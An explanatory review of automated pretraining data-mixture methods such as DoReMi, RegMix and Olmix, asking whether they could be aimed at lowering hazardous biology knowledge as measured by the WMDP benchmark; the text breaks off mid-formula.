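# Using automated data-mixture optimization for safety objectives in language model pretraining

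## What a data mixture is and what optimizing one for safety would mean

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous corpus. The corpus combines many sources, such as web pages, computer code, encyclopedias and scientific papers. A data mixture is the proportion of training text drawn from each source. Because the total amount of training is fixed, using more of one kind of text means using less of another, and the proportions strongly affect how well the model performs. For years developers set them by hand or by a simple rule, such as sampling each source according to its size. Since 2023 researchers have built methods, including DoReMi, RegMix and Olmix, that choose the proportions automatically to improve general performance.

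A mixture optimizer could in principle also target safety. For example, a developer might want a model that knows less about making a pathogen more dangerous but is otherwise as capable as before. Researchers have barely tested whether a mixture optimizer can produce such a model, and the question remains open.

### Domains, weights and scores

Models process text as tokens, which are typically words or parts of words, and developers measure the amount of training in tokens. A domain is a group of training texts that developers handle as one unit. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coarse domains, based on the source of the text (such as Wikipedia), from finer ones based on its topic (such as health). The domain weights, written $p$, give each domain's share of the training tokens, so they are non-negative and sum to one. In a run of $R$ tokens, domain $i$ supplies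 $p_i \cdot R$ tokens.

Suppose a developer has a budget of 100 billion tokens and three domains.

| Mixture | Web | Code | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 (50 billion) | 0.30 (30 billion) | 0.20 (20 billion) |
| More health | 0.40 (40 billion) | 0.24 (24 billion) | 0.36 (36 billion) |
| Less health | 0.60 (60 billion) | 0.36 (36 billion) | 0.04 (4 billion) |

Web and code keep their ratio of five to three. Raising health by 16 billion tokens takes 10 billion from web and 6 billion from code, and cutting it by 16 billion returns the same amounts. A developer who reduces a risky domain's share therefore also trains the model on more of everything else, including any hazardous text in the web domain. Because the 4 billion health tokens that remain are a random sample, the cut also reduces vaccine advice by the same factor as dangerous text. Filtering is more precise because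 it removes only selected documents or tokens, which amounts to giving them zero weight.

To compare mixtures, developers need a score for the model that each one produces. The basic score in pretraining is the loss, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models*, define as the average negative log-likelihood per token:

$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{z=1}^{|x|} \log P(x_z \mid x_1, \dots, x_{z-1})$$

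Here $|x|$ is the number of tokens in a passage, and $P$ is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. A high loss means the model assigned low probability to the text that came next.

Bits per byte is a measure related to the loss, used for questions with a known answer. The developer takes the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer and divides it by the answer's length in bytes. If a model gives probability 1/16 to a four-byte answer, the result is 4 bits divided by 4 bytes, or 1 bit per byte. If the probability is 1/256, the result is 2 bits per byte. A lower figure means the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The developer wants the figure to fall on an algebra test and rise on a test of hazardous knowledge, so optimizing a mixture for safety means finding a single set of mixture weights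 that does both.

Nobody can afford to train a full-size model on every candidate mixture. The target model is the large one for which the developer is choosing the mixture; proxy models are small ones that stand in for it. In the approach behind RegMix and Olmix, the developer trains a swarm of proxies, each on a different mixture, and fits a regression function, the surrogate, that predicts a score from the weights. A solver then looks for the weights with the best predicted score. DoReMi adjusts the weights in the course of one or two small runs instead. In Chen, Murray and colleagues' notation the goal is the mixture

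$$p^* = \arg\min_p \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(p)$$

where $f_i(p)$ is the bits per byte on task $i$ of a target model trained on mixture $p$. Their $n$ is 52, and the tasks cover math, code and commonsense question answering.

### The question

Hazardous knowledge is knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm, with biological and chemical weapons as the usual examples. Researchers measure it with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones, most commonly those in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Amazon's safety evaluation, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), used 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions from WMDP, all four-option multiple choice.

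Let $p_0$ be the mixture that an optimizer picks for general performance alone. The first question is whether another mixture of the same corpus, at the same token budget, would produce a target model that matches the $p_0$ model on the general metric, within measurement noise, but does clearly worse on the hazard metric. The second is whether the optimizer can find that mixture from small runs.

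Most of the difficulty is in keeping general performance equal. Any developer can produce a model that is ignorant of dangerous virology by training it on no science at all, but that model would also lack related benign knowledge, such as the biology a medical student needs. A general metric made up mostly of math and code might barely reflect this gap.

Optimizing the mixture for safety should yield at least some gain. If $p_0$ is a smooth optimum for general performance, a small step away from it reduces performance in proportion to the square of the step, while the hazard metric usually changes in proportion to the step itself. A developer should therefore be able to reduce hazardous knowledge slightly with almost no loss of general performance. This argument doesn't establish how large the reduction would be, and a reduction of one percent would be too small to be useful.

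### Why the idea appeals

Optimizing a mixture for safety is attractive mainly because it takes little extra compute for a developer who has already trained a swarm of proxy models to optimize mixtures for capability. Chen, Murray and colleagues recommend at least $3(m+1)$ proxy runs for $m$ domains, which comes to 75 for the 24 web topics in their main experiments. Their proxies had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens each. Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so the 75 runs use about 7% of the compute needed to train one of their target models, which had 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens.

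They also fit a separate regression function for every task, so a developer can add a hazard metric by testing each existing proxy on it, fitting one more function and solving the optimization again. Testing a proxy on the 1,681 WMDP questions above would mean processing about 840,000 tokens, at a generous 500 tokens per question, compared with 3 billion tokens to train it.

This saving applies only to the search. The developer still has to train a model near the target's size on the new mixture to test the prediction. The old swarm may also be of little use. If every proxy was trained on virology and nutrition in the same ratio, because both were in one health domain, regression can't separate their effects, and splitting the domain requires training new proxies.

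### Five premises

The case for "yes" rests on five premises, and a practical result needs all of them.

1. *A number can measure hazardous knowledge.* WMDP supplies a number. Its creators reviewed the questions and took out operationally sensitive information before release, as *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a paper on dual-use knowledge, notes. What remains is background to the dangerous material, so the premise is really that a model ignorant of the background is also ignorant of what lies behind it.

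2. *That number fits into the optimizer's objective.* Researchers have already swapped one target for another. *Organize the Web* (2025) adapts the method of *RegMix* (2024) to improve two chosen benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and HellaSwag (everyday commonsense), and the two call for different text. Chen, Murray and colleagues even ran their optimizer backwards, toward higher bits per byte, though only to build a deliberately poor mixture for a diagnostic. Pursuing two goals at once is harder than replacing one with another. *RegMix-D* (2026), a later variant with a single validation loss as its signal, leaves multiple targets to future work and calls the extension non-trivial.

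3. *The domains separate hazardous text from useful text.* If dangerous and benign biology sit in the same domain in fixed proportions, no choice of weights can pull them apart. There is an early warning in *Organize the Web*, where more text from the Science & Technology topic favours MMLU. That topic is also a plausible home for the text that a hazard target would push down.

4. *Small runs predict large ones.* RegMix assumes that the ranking of mixtures stays largely the same as models grow. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) observes that relatively few studies have examined systematically when conclusions from proxies carry over to large models. Hazardous knowledge could be an awkward case. A paper on biological models, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), cites work by Rathi and Radford on GPT-2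 models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering lowered performance on the removed subject more in the larger models. If the size of the effect depends on scale, a proxy could get the direction right and the amount wrong.

5. *The gain survives later training and the pressure of the search itself.* Pretraining is followed by further stages, and Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey of the field, point out that developers mostly choose the mixture for each stage separately. A later stage could put back what the first left out. The search brings a different danger, since a solver that hunts for the best predicted score will also find the places where the prediction is wrong. Chen, Murray and colleagues saw a mild form of this with ordinary targets: the mixture with the best predicted score did not produce the best 1-billion-parameter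 model, and a penalty for straying from the corpus's natural proportions helped.

Premise 2 is largely a matter of engineering. Premise 3 looks the most fragile, because a better solver or a larger swarm would not fix a failure there, and the domains themselves would have to change.

### What researchers have tried

Eight searches on 4 December 2026, six of the preprint server arXiv and two of the wider web, found no published pretraining run in which developers gave a mixture optimizer a hazardous-knowledge target. Such a run may well exist, because the searches omitted some possible wordings, such as "negative weight" and "anti-target", and could not reach unpublished work inside AI companies.

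The searches did find plenty of related work. Developers who want models to have less hazardous knowledge have generally filtered the pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used a classifier to find and remove harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch on the rest. The models' margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, and they kept their useful capabilities. The Deep Ignorance experiment filtered text about dual-use biology.

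Models of biological sequences follow the same pattern. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and that those of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. The paper also describes an alternative, which is to train the model so that dual-use knowledge is confined to a small set of parameters that the developer can delete before release. Neither technique involves a search over domain weights. The pretraining safety work in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) doesn't involve one either. It consists of filtering, mainly for explicit content and personal data, and detection tailored to individual harms is still only planned.

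This preference makes sense because a developer who can identify the hazardous documents can delete them without guessing at weights. Mixture optimization would have to help where a classifier falls short, for instance where a model assembles dangerous knowledge from many documents that each look harmless. In principle, the surrogate has an advantage there because it responds to a domain's effect on the trained model, regardless of how the individual documents look, but the domains must be fine enough for that effect to show.

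Other researchers have changed the proportions of pretraining text for a safety purpose without an optimizer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters with varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and the effect weakened but persisted through later training. The make-up of the corpus can therefore have a large effect on a safety measure, although this study measured only a model's readiness to behave badly, which is separate from what it knows.

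The nearest precedent that uses an automatic method is *AutoMixAlign* (2025), which balances data for helpfulness against data for harmlessness. It does this in preference optimization, a later stage in which a model that already has its knowledge from pretraining learns from comparisons between better and worse answers.

Most research on pretraining mixtures has not measured safety. The ethics statement in *RegMix* covers under-represented domains and energy use. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), which reweights the loss of each domain during training, addresses safety more directly. It states that reweighting may change the influence of harmful content, that the study did not evaluate this, and that readers should not take its gains as evidence of improved safety. Chen, Miao and colleagues list connecting mixture optimization more closely with alignment and safety as a direction for future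 work.

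## How automated methods choose domain weights

The two main families of automatic methods for choosing domain weights are those that adjust the weights during a small training run, as DoReMi does, and those that fit a surrogate model to a swarm of proxy runs, as RegMix and Olmix do. Only the swarm methods offer an obvious way to include a safety target, because a surrogate can predict any score the developer can measure on a proxy, whereas DoReMi uses only the losses on the training domains.

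### DoReMi: adjusting the weights during a small run

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023), short for Domain Reweighting with Minimax Optimization, aims to find weights that give good results on every domain, without picking any test tasks in advance. It compares the losses of the proxy and a second small model, the reference, to find the domains where the proxy can still improve. High loss alone doesn't identify these domains, because some text is inherently hard to predict. A list of random serial numbers, for example, has a high loss however long a model trains on it.

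The developer first trains the reference model in the ordinary way on a starting mixture, for example one that samples each domain according to its size. The next step is to train a proxy of the same size with group distributionally robust optimization, a technique that trains a model for its worst group of data instead of its average. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{p}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \left[ L_i(\theta) - L_i^{\text{ref}} \right]$$

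Here $\theta$ denotes the proxy's parameters, $L_i(\theta)$ is the proxy's average loss per token on domain $i$, and $L_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's. The difference in brackets is the excess loss. A large value means the reference model predicts the domain much better than the proxy does so far. For any proxy, the maximum over $p$ puts all the weight on the domain with the largest excess, and training then changes $\theta$ to reduce that excess.

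In practice the algorithm alternates between the two. At each step it draws a batch with equal expected shares from all domains and computes the excess loss token by token, counting negative values as zero. Averaging over a domain's tokens gives $e_i$, and the weights change as follows:

$$p_i' = p_i \, e^{\eta e_i}, \qquad p_i \leftarrow (1-s)\,\frac{p_i'}{\sum_{j} p_j'} + \frac{s}{m}$$

Xie and colleagues set the step size $\eta$ to 1 and the smoothing constant $s$, which keeps every domain's weight above zero, to 0.001. If three domains start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the update multiplies their weights by 1.65, 1.22 and 1. After rescaling, the weights are about 0.426, 0.316 and 0.258. The updates compound, so a domain where the proxy's loss stays above the reference model's gains weight quickly. The algorithm then updates the proxy, scaling the loss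 on each domain by that domain's new weight.

The weights at the last step would depend heavily on the last few batches, so DoReMi returns the average over all $T$ steps:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p^{(t)}$$

The developer discards the proxy, samples a new dataset according to $\bar{p}$ and trains the target model on it normally.

Xie and colleagues tested DoReMi on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 domains, using two 280-million-parameter models to choose weights for an 8-billion-parameter target. Compared with the Pile's default weights, which its creators chose by hand, DoReMi's weights raised the target's average accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on five question-answering and text-completion tasks, with one worked example given per question. The target reached the baseline's final accuracy in 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models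 took 8% of the compute needed to train the target.

The weights changed a lot. Pile-CC, which consists of general web pages, went from 11% of the mixture to 61%. Biomedical papers from PubMed Central fell from 10.7% to 0.5%, and PubMed abstracts from 8.5% to 1.1%. The new model still had a lower loss than the baseline on all 22 domains, including both PubMed ones, even though it had trained on about a twelfth as much PubMed text.

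This result shows that lowering a domain's weight doesn't guarantee a model that is worse at that domain, which is a problem for anyone hoping to reduce a model's knowledge this way. Xie and colleagues suggest that the easiest and hardest domains need few samples, and that training on text of medium difficulty improves performance on the rest. A hazard metric might still have shown a drop in dangerous knowledge, because predicting a biomedical paper well is different from answering questions about virology.

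DoReMi also did well without seeing its test tasks. Xie and colleagues ran it repeatedly on a second dataset, which Google had built for its GLaM model, starting each round from the mixture the previous round produced. After two rounds, the resulting model was about as accurate as one whose domain weights Google had tuned using those tasks.

The method is less reliable as the proxy grows. A 1-billion-parameter proxy gave most of the extra weight to a different web domain, OpenWebText2, and produced a smaller gain in an 8-billion-parameter target model than the 280-million-parameter proxy did. The larger proxy also had a higher loss than an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model on every domain. Xie and colleagues suspect the cause is that the proxy is trained by rescaling losses, whereas the target model is trained on more or less text from each domain.

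### RegMix: a swarm and a regression

RegMix built the swarm by drawing random mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard probability distribution over sets of shares that sum to one. It centred the distribution on the natural proportions of the corpus and varied how tightly the samples clustered, so that some mixtures were dominated by a few domains and others were much more even.

Their main experiment used the 17 Pile domains that were still available without copyright problems. It went as follows:

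1. Train 512 proxies, nominally of 1 million parameters each, on 1 billion tokens apiece.
2. Measure each proxy's loss on held-out text from Pile-CC.
3. Fit a surrogate that predicts this loss from the 17 domain weights. The preferred choice was LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before.
4. Predict the loss for a very large number of new mixtures, average the 100 best, and train the target model on the result.

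In step 4, predicting the loss for a million mixtures takes less than ten seconds of processor time. Averaging makes the choice depend less on a single prediction that might be wrong.

To check the method, the developers trained 64 models of 1 billion parameters on different mixtures, with 25 billion tokens each. The mixture that RegMix had picked beforehand achieved the lowest Pile-CC loss. Training all the proxy models took about 2% of the compute needed to train one of these larger models. *RegMix* also reports that adding proxies improves predictions more than training each one for longer. Using 512 proxies trained on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than using 128 proxies trained on 0.8 billion each.

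The gain in capability was modest. On 14 tasks, the RegMix model averaged 47.3, compared with 45.1 for the Pile's default weights and 46.8 for DoReMi's. DoReMi may have been at a disadvantage because the RegMix developers rescaled its published weights from 22 domains to 17. A model trained only on Pile-CC, which is general web text, also averaged 46.8. Training on web text alone therefore achieved most of the improvement over the default weights, and RegMix's search added another half point.

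RegMix also beat the alternatives in an experiment that removed Pile-CC from the training corpus and used the other domains to minimize loss on Pile-CC. The optimization target can therefore be text that the models never trained on. This matters for safety because a hazard metric would usually be such a target, since developers try to keep test questions out of the training data.

### The log-linear law

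A surrogate built from decision trees can take almost any shape, so it needs many proxies to pin it down. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, looked for a simple formula that would need fewer. They started with small models trained on five mixtures of two domains, computer code from GitHub and web text from Pile-CC. After they subtracted a constant from a domain's loss, the logarithm of what remained fell in a straight line as the domain's share rose. They then compared four ways of extending this pattern to more domains and settled on

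$$L_i(p) = c_i + b_i \exp\left(\sum_{j=1}^{m} t_{ij}\, p_j\right)$$

The constant $c_i$ is the part of the loss on domain $i$ that no change of mixture can remove. The positive coefficient $b_i$ sets the scale of the rest. The coefficient $t_{ij}$ describes how training on domain $j$ affects performance on domain $i$, and is negative when the training helps and positive when it hurts.

In a test with three domains, the formula, fitted to 24 mixtures, predicted the losses for eight others. Its average error on GitHub was 0.037, compared with 0.876 for guessing the midpoint of the observed range. A formula with more coefficients was slightly more accurate on two of the domains, but not by enough to justify the extra coefficients.

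The three mixtures of web, code and health text from the previous section can illustrate the formula. In this invented example, the formula fitted to a health test has $c = 0.6$, $b = 1$ and coefficients of 0 for web, 0.2 for code and −3 for health.

| Mixture | Health share | Predicted score (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| More health | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Starting point | 0.20 | 1.18 |
| Less health | 0.04 | 1.55 |

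Adding 16 percentage points of health text improves the score by 0.22, and removing 16 points worsens it by 0.37. The formula has diminishing returns built in, so if a domain helps on a test, each percentage point of its share matters more when that share is small. If hazardous knowledge follows the same curve, a small cut to a large domain will do little, and most of the effect will come as the share approaches zero.

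The fitted coefficients for five broad groups of text in the Pile showed that performance on a group depended mainly on training text from the same group. But training on dialogue also improved performance on internet text, and training on code and mathematics worsened performance on prose.

Ye and colleagues allowed for the possibility that the best mixture changes with model size. They trained models of 70, 160, 305 and 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures. For each mixture, they extrapolated the loss first to a longer run and then to a larger model, using standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls with more training or more parameters. They then fitted the mixing formula to the extrapolated losses. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture for 100 billion tokens matched the default mixture's final performance in 73% of the steps. They estimated that the default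 mixture would need 48% more steps to match the new mixture's final performance. Their mixture also gave a lower loss than DoReMi's.

Ye and colleagues also applied the formula to continued pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing model further on new data. They wanted to teach more Python to a 70-million-parameter model trained on the Pile. From runs on four mixtures, they predicted what share of Python would leave the model's loss on the Pile unchanged, and a training run confirmed the prediction. A safety target also requires holding one score constant while changing another, but the second score has to get worse.

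### Olmix: comparing the choices

By 2026 a developer could choose among many such methods, and their creators disagreed about almost every setting.

| Method | Small runs | Proxy size (parameters) | Surrogate | Score to minimize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoReMi | 2, including the reference | 280 million | none | worst excess loss on any domain |
| RegMix | 512 | 1 million (nominal) | decision trees | loss on Pile-CC |
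| Data mixing laws | 20 mixtures at each of 4 sizes | 70 to 410 million | log-linear | loss on the Pile's validation set |
| Olmix | at least $3(m+1)$ | 30 million | log-linear, one per task | average bits per byte on 52 tasks |

Two studies led by Mayee Chen have tried to explain the disagreement. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that existing methods all minimize average loss under some assumption about how loss depends on the mixture. They found that the methods gave inconsistent results because they set the parameters of that assumption inaccurately. Their method, Aioli, estimates those parameters and updates the mixture during training.

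Olmix gives the fuller account. Chen, Murray and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, developed it for pretraining Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They varied one setting at a time on the same 24 web topics and judged the results by training target models.

The function they settled on for each task is

$$\hat{f}_i(p) = c_i + \exp(A_i \cdot p)$$

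This is the formula from *Data Mixing Laws* without the coefficient $b_i$, which is redundant. Because the weights sum to one, adding $\ln b_i$ to every entry of $A_i$ multiplies the exponential by $b_i$. The $m$ entries of $A_i$ and the constant $c_i$ make $m+1$ unknowns, so a unique fit takes at least $m+1$ proxies.

Chen, Murray and colleagues tried one to five times that minimum number of runs with 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains. The error was close to zero from three times upward for every number of domains they tested, so they recommend $3(m+1)$ runs. The number of runs therefore grows linearly with the number of domains, which helps with a safety target because it may need many narrow domains.

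The number of proxies also explains why earlier researchers each found a different surrogate to be best. A power-law formula called BiMix gave the most accurate predictions with 25 proxies, and the log-linear form did from 75 on. LightGBM needed more than 118 proxies to fit well, so it suited RegMix, which used 512.

Fitting one function per task instead of one for the average also raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.866 to 0.983, and improved the target model's average score from 0.774 to 0.765 bits per byte.

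In the same comparison, Chen, Murray and colleagues found 1-million-parameter proxies unreliable and those with at least 15 million much better. They also found that the "1M" model in the public RegMix code has closer to 15 million parameters. The discrepancy may arise because *RegMix* counts parameters without the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers), which make up most of a very small model.

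The results also depend on how the developer samples the mixtures. A swarm in which some proxies skip whole domains gave better results than one in which every proxy saw every domain when the domains were defined by topic, but worse results when they were defined by source. Chen, Murray and colleagues think this is because the best mixtures of topics leave out some uninformative ones, such as adult content, whereas developers had already selected the sources for their quality. Anyone who wants to know what happens when a hazardous topic gets zero weight would in any case need proxies that skip it, because the surrogate would otherwise have to extrapolate.

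### The limit on repetition

An optimizer that ignores the size of each domain may ask for more text than exists. Training can repeat a domain a few times with little harm, but heavy repetition degrades the model. Olmix therefore limits each weight:

$$p_j \le \frac{k N_j}{R}$$

Here $N_j$ is the number of tokens available in domain $j$, $R$ is the length of the training run in tokens and $k$ is the maximum number of times the model may see the same text. If a corpus has 5 billion tokens of health text, the run is 100 billion tokens long and $k$ is 4, the health share can be at most 0.20.

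Chen, Murray and colleagues got the best results by applying this limit only when solving for the final mixture. With $k = 4$, the target model scored 0.765 bits per byte. When they also restricted the swarm, it scored 0.786, probably because the proxies covered less of the space of mixtures.

Relaxing the limit changed the chosen weights considerably. The share of software development text rose steadily and that of literature fell, apparently because literature had been a substitute for better text that had run out. The same substitution could happen when a safety target takes tokens away from a domain. If the most useful alternatives are already at their limits, the tokens have to go to less useful text, and reducing hazardous knowledge lowers general performance more than it would with unlimited data.

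### Why the best predicted mixture was not the best real one

With the functions fitted, choosing the mixture is a mathematical problem. Each $\hat{f}_i$ is convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere like a bowl, and so is their average. Standard software can find the exact minimum of a convex function. (This convenience depends on wanting every score to fall, so a hazard metric that should rise can destroy it.)

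Chen, Murray and colleagues compared the exact minimum with two alternatives. One was RegMix's approach of predicting scores for many random mixtures. The other kept the exact solver but added a penalty for departing from the natural distribution $p^{\text{nat}}$, in which each domain's weight is proportional to its size:

$$\min_p\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{f}_i(p) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{p_j^{\text{nat}}}$$

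The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two mixtures are the same. The constant $\lambda$ controls how strongly this term counts, and the values tested were 0.01 and 0.05.

The exact solver's predicted score got worse as the penalty grew from zero, but the stronger penalty produced the best target model. Random search did poorly.

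They attribute this to two kinds of error. The fitted functions don't describe the proxies perfectly, and the proxies don't behave exactly like the target model. An exact solver makes both errors more damaging because it favors mixtures whose predicted scores are too good. If a hundred mixtures are equally good in reality, but each predicted score is slightly off in a random direction, the mixture with the best prediction will be the one whose error improves its score the most. The solver considers every possible mixture, so it selects from far more than a hundred such errors.

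The penalty helps by keeping the solution near the natural distribution. The swarm was also centred there, so the surrogate probably has more data nearby and smaller prediction errors. RegMix averages the 100 best mixtures, which similarly reduces the effect of any one bad prediction.

A developer with a safety target would have to account for the penalty, because it pulls a hazardous domain back toward its natural share. The pull is fairly weak. Suppose the natural distribution is 50% web, 30% code and 20% health. Cutting health to 4% gives a KL divergence of 0.11, so with $\lambda = 0.05$ the penalty is about 0.006 bits per byte. Removing health entirely raises it to 0.011. But the differences between competing mixtures are often just as small. For example, fitting one function per task instead of one for the average improved the target model by 0.009. If the hazard term has a small weight,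 the optimizer could easily leave the domain's share almost unchanged. The developer could measure the distance from a different starting mixture, one that already has less of the hazardous domain, but the swarm should then be centred on that mixture too.

### Updating a mixture when the domains change

Corpora change during development as people add, remove, revise and split datasets. Repeating the whole procedure each time takes a lot of compute, so Chen, Murray and colleagues also tested reusing part of the old mixture. They kept the ratios among the unaffected domains fixed, treated those domains as one block and optimized only the weights of the block and the changed domains.

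Over five updates that ended with 64 domains, this method used 74% fewer proxy runs than starting again after each update. It retained 95% of the benefit and improved performance on the test tasks by 11.6% over the natural distribution.

This greatly reduces the number of runs needed to refine domains for safety. Suppose a developer with 24 topics wants to split health into virology, other biology and general medicine. Recomputing the weights of all 26 domains would take 81 runs by the $3(m+1)$ rule. Reuse would take 15, because the developer would only need to optimize the weights of the three new domains and the block of 23 unchanged topics.

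The shortcut works best when the frozen domains and the changed ones affect different tasks. Virology probably wouldn't meet this condition, because a frozen science topic is likely to affect the same biology questions. For such cases, Chen, Murray and colleagues propose recomputing some of the unaffected domains too. In their experiments, this raised the share of the benefit retained to 98% while still saving 67% of the runs.

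### Newer methods

Each new method has beaten its predecessors in tests run by its own developers, but a method's reported gain varies considerably between papers. DoReMi improved on the Pile's default weights by 6.5 points in its original paper, by 1.7 in *RegMix* and by 2.3 in *RegMix-D*, although the tasks and model sizes differed. The assumptions that the most recent methods drop are more interesting than their reported scores.

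RegMix-D lets the mixture change during training. The original RegMix uses only each proxy's final loss, while RegMix-D also records losses during the run and trains its surrogate to predict the next loss from the current step, mixture and loss. The developer can then choose a new mixture at several points in training, five in the main experiments. An offline version plans the whole schedule in advance by feeding each prediction into the next. An online version uses the target model's actual loss at each point, corrected for the difference in size between target and proxy.

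The online version averaged 48.44 on 13 tasks, compared with 47.41 for RegMix, and still reached 48.15 with a quarter as many proxies. For a safety target, a schedule, unlike a fixed mixture, also requires deciding when the model should see a hazardous domain.

*CAUSALMIX* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for changes in the documents within each domain. If a developer replaces half of a domain's documents, a weight of 0.2 for that domain no longer describes the same training data. The method therefore represents the available data by features such as writing style and difficulty, and estimates how much a larger share of each domain would help, given those features. It subtracts the part that the features alone can predict from both the mixture and the score, then estimates how the remainders are related.

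They fitted this model to 512 runs of a 0.5-billion-parameter model and used it to choose a mixture for a 7-billion-parameter one. Their data was for fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns from example answers, so the result doesn't carry over directly to pretraining. One of their five domains consisted of examples about safety and refusing requests.

Other researchers have proposed new formulas. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) presents an extended linear regression model whose mixtures gave a lower loss than those from the exponential law, RegMix or BiMix in all four settings tested. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) includes model size in its law, because the formula in *Data Mixing Laws* needs additional runs to extrapolate to larger models. The largest model tested had 55 billion parameters, of which about 1.2 billion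 are active for any one token.

Two methods described in the survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues, MixMin and Mixtures of Data Experts, avoid training a proxy for every mixture. The developer instead trains one model per domain and combines the models' predictions in different proportions to approximate a model trained on the mixed data. This approximation is accurate only under idealized conditions. It might be poor for hazardous knowledge that a model pieces together from several domains, since no single-domain model would have it.

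Like DoReMi, ByDoRe adjusts the weights during a single run. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) show in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* that DoReMi's weights swing widely from step to step, so their average takes a great deal of data to settle. They also object to the swarm methods, giving an example in which the ranking of domains at a small data scale reversed with ten times as much data.

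ByDoRe, introduced by Yuan and colleagues, keeps a probability distribution over mixtures instead of a single set of weights. At each step, a small network takes the current loss on every domain as input and outputs a distribution. The algorithm draws a mixture from it, trains the proxy model on a batch, and adjusts the network according to whether the change helped on a validation set. Yuan and colleagues report that ByDoRe matches RegMix's general accuracy with 0.8% of the training compute, and beats it by 5.2 points on specialized targets with 1.2% of the compute.

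Unlike DoReMi, ByDoRe uses a validation set that the developer chooses, so a method of this type can aim at a particular outcome without a swarm. Using such a method for safety would still require a second term that rewards higher loss on hazardous text, because Yuan and colleagues designed ByDoRe only to improve performance on the validation set.

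## Measuring hazardous knowledge, and what filtering it out has achieved

With any optimizer, the safety target must be a number that developers can measure on a trained model. For hazardous biology, researchers often use the model's score on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP benchmark. Filtering experiments are a good test of this score because researchers remove hazardous text and can check whether it falls.

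### What the score represents

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) divides biological knowledge into three levels. General biology, such as what mitochondria do, is worth keeping. Instructions for building a weapon are too dangerous to put in a public test. WMDP covers the level in between, expert topics such as advanced virology. Its questions deal with precursors to the dangerous material, components of it, and closely related knowledge.

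Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, starting from accounts of how an attacker might proceed. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question. The whole benchmark, which also covers chemistry and cybersecurity, cost more than $200,000 to develop.

A low score is more informative than a high one. Li and colleagues argue that a low-scoring model probably lacks knowledge an attacker would need, while a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

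The WMDP-Bio score measures factual knowledge rather than real-world danger. In *Deep Ignorance*, the largest open experiment on filtering out hazardous biology, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that helping with a real weapon may also require skills such as interpreting images and using software tools. Some WMDP-Bio questions cover facts that an unskilled person could find online. Li and colleagues report that models with lower scores were also less capable of malicious use, but neither paper estimates how much the risk changes for a given change in score.

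A hazard metric also differs from a refusal rate, because a model that refuses dangerous requests still has the knowledge, and users can often extract it with a cleverly worded prompt. Proxy models have had no refusal training, so refusals can't distort their scores.

General skill in biology is harder to separate from hazardous knowledge. If a model's WMDP-Bio and college biology scores fall equally, the model has become worse at biology in general. O'Brien and colleagues therefore split MMLU, the broad exam benchmark, into 53 topics outside biology and a separate set of high-school and college biology questions. They left virology and medical genomics out of both because these topics overlap heavily with WMDP-Bio.

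### Shortcuts in the questions

Always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options. A model can therefore score above chance by recognizing patterns in how people write multiple-choice questions.

To find the affected questions, O'Brien and colleagues showed three large language models only the four answer options for each question. The models scored 55%, 51% and 50%. All three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected from independent random guessing. The other 868 questions make up the Robust subset.

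The Robust subset only partly fixes this problem. After subtracting the 405 questions from each model's total, the best of the three models still scores 34% on the subset without seeing the questions, and the others score 29% and 27%. A score in the low thirties may therefore reflect skilled guessing as much as knowledge of the subject.

The second repair hides the options from the model. In a cloze test, the model sees only the question, and the researchers calculate how probable it finds each of the four answers separately. The model's choice is

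$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{k}\ \frac{1}{|a_k|}\log P(a_k \mid x)$$

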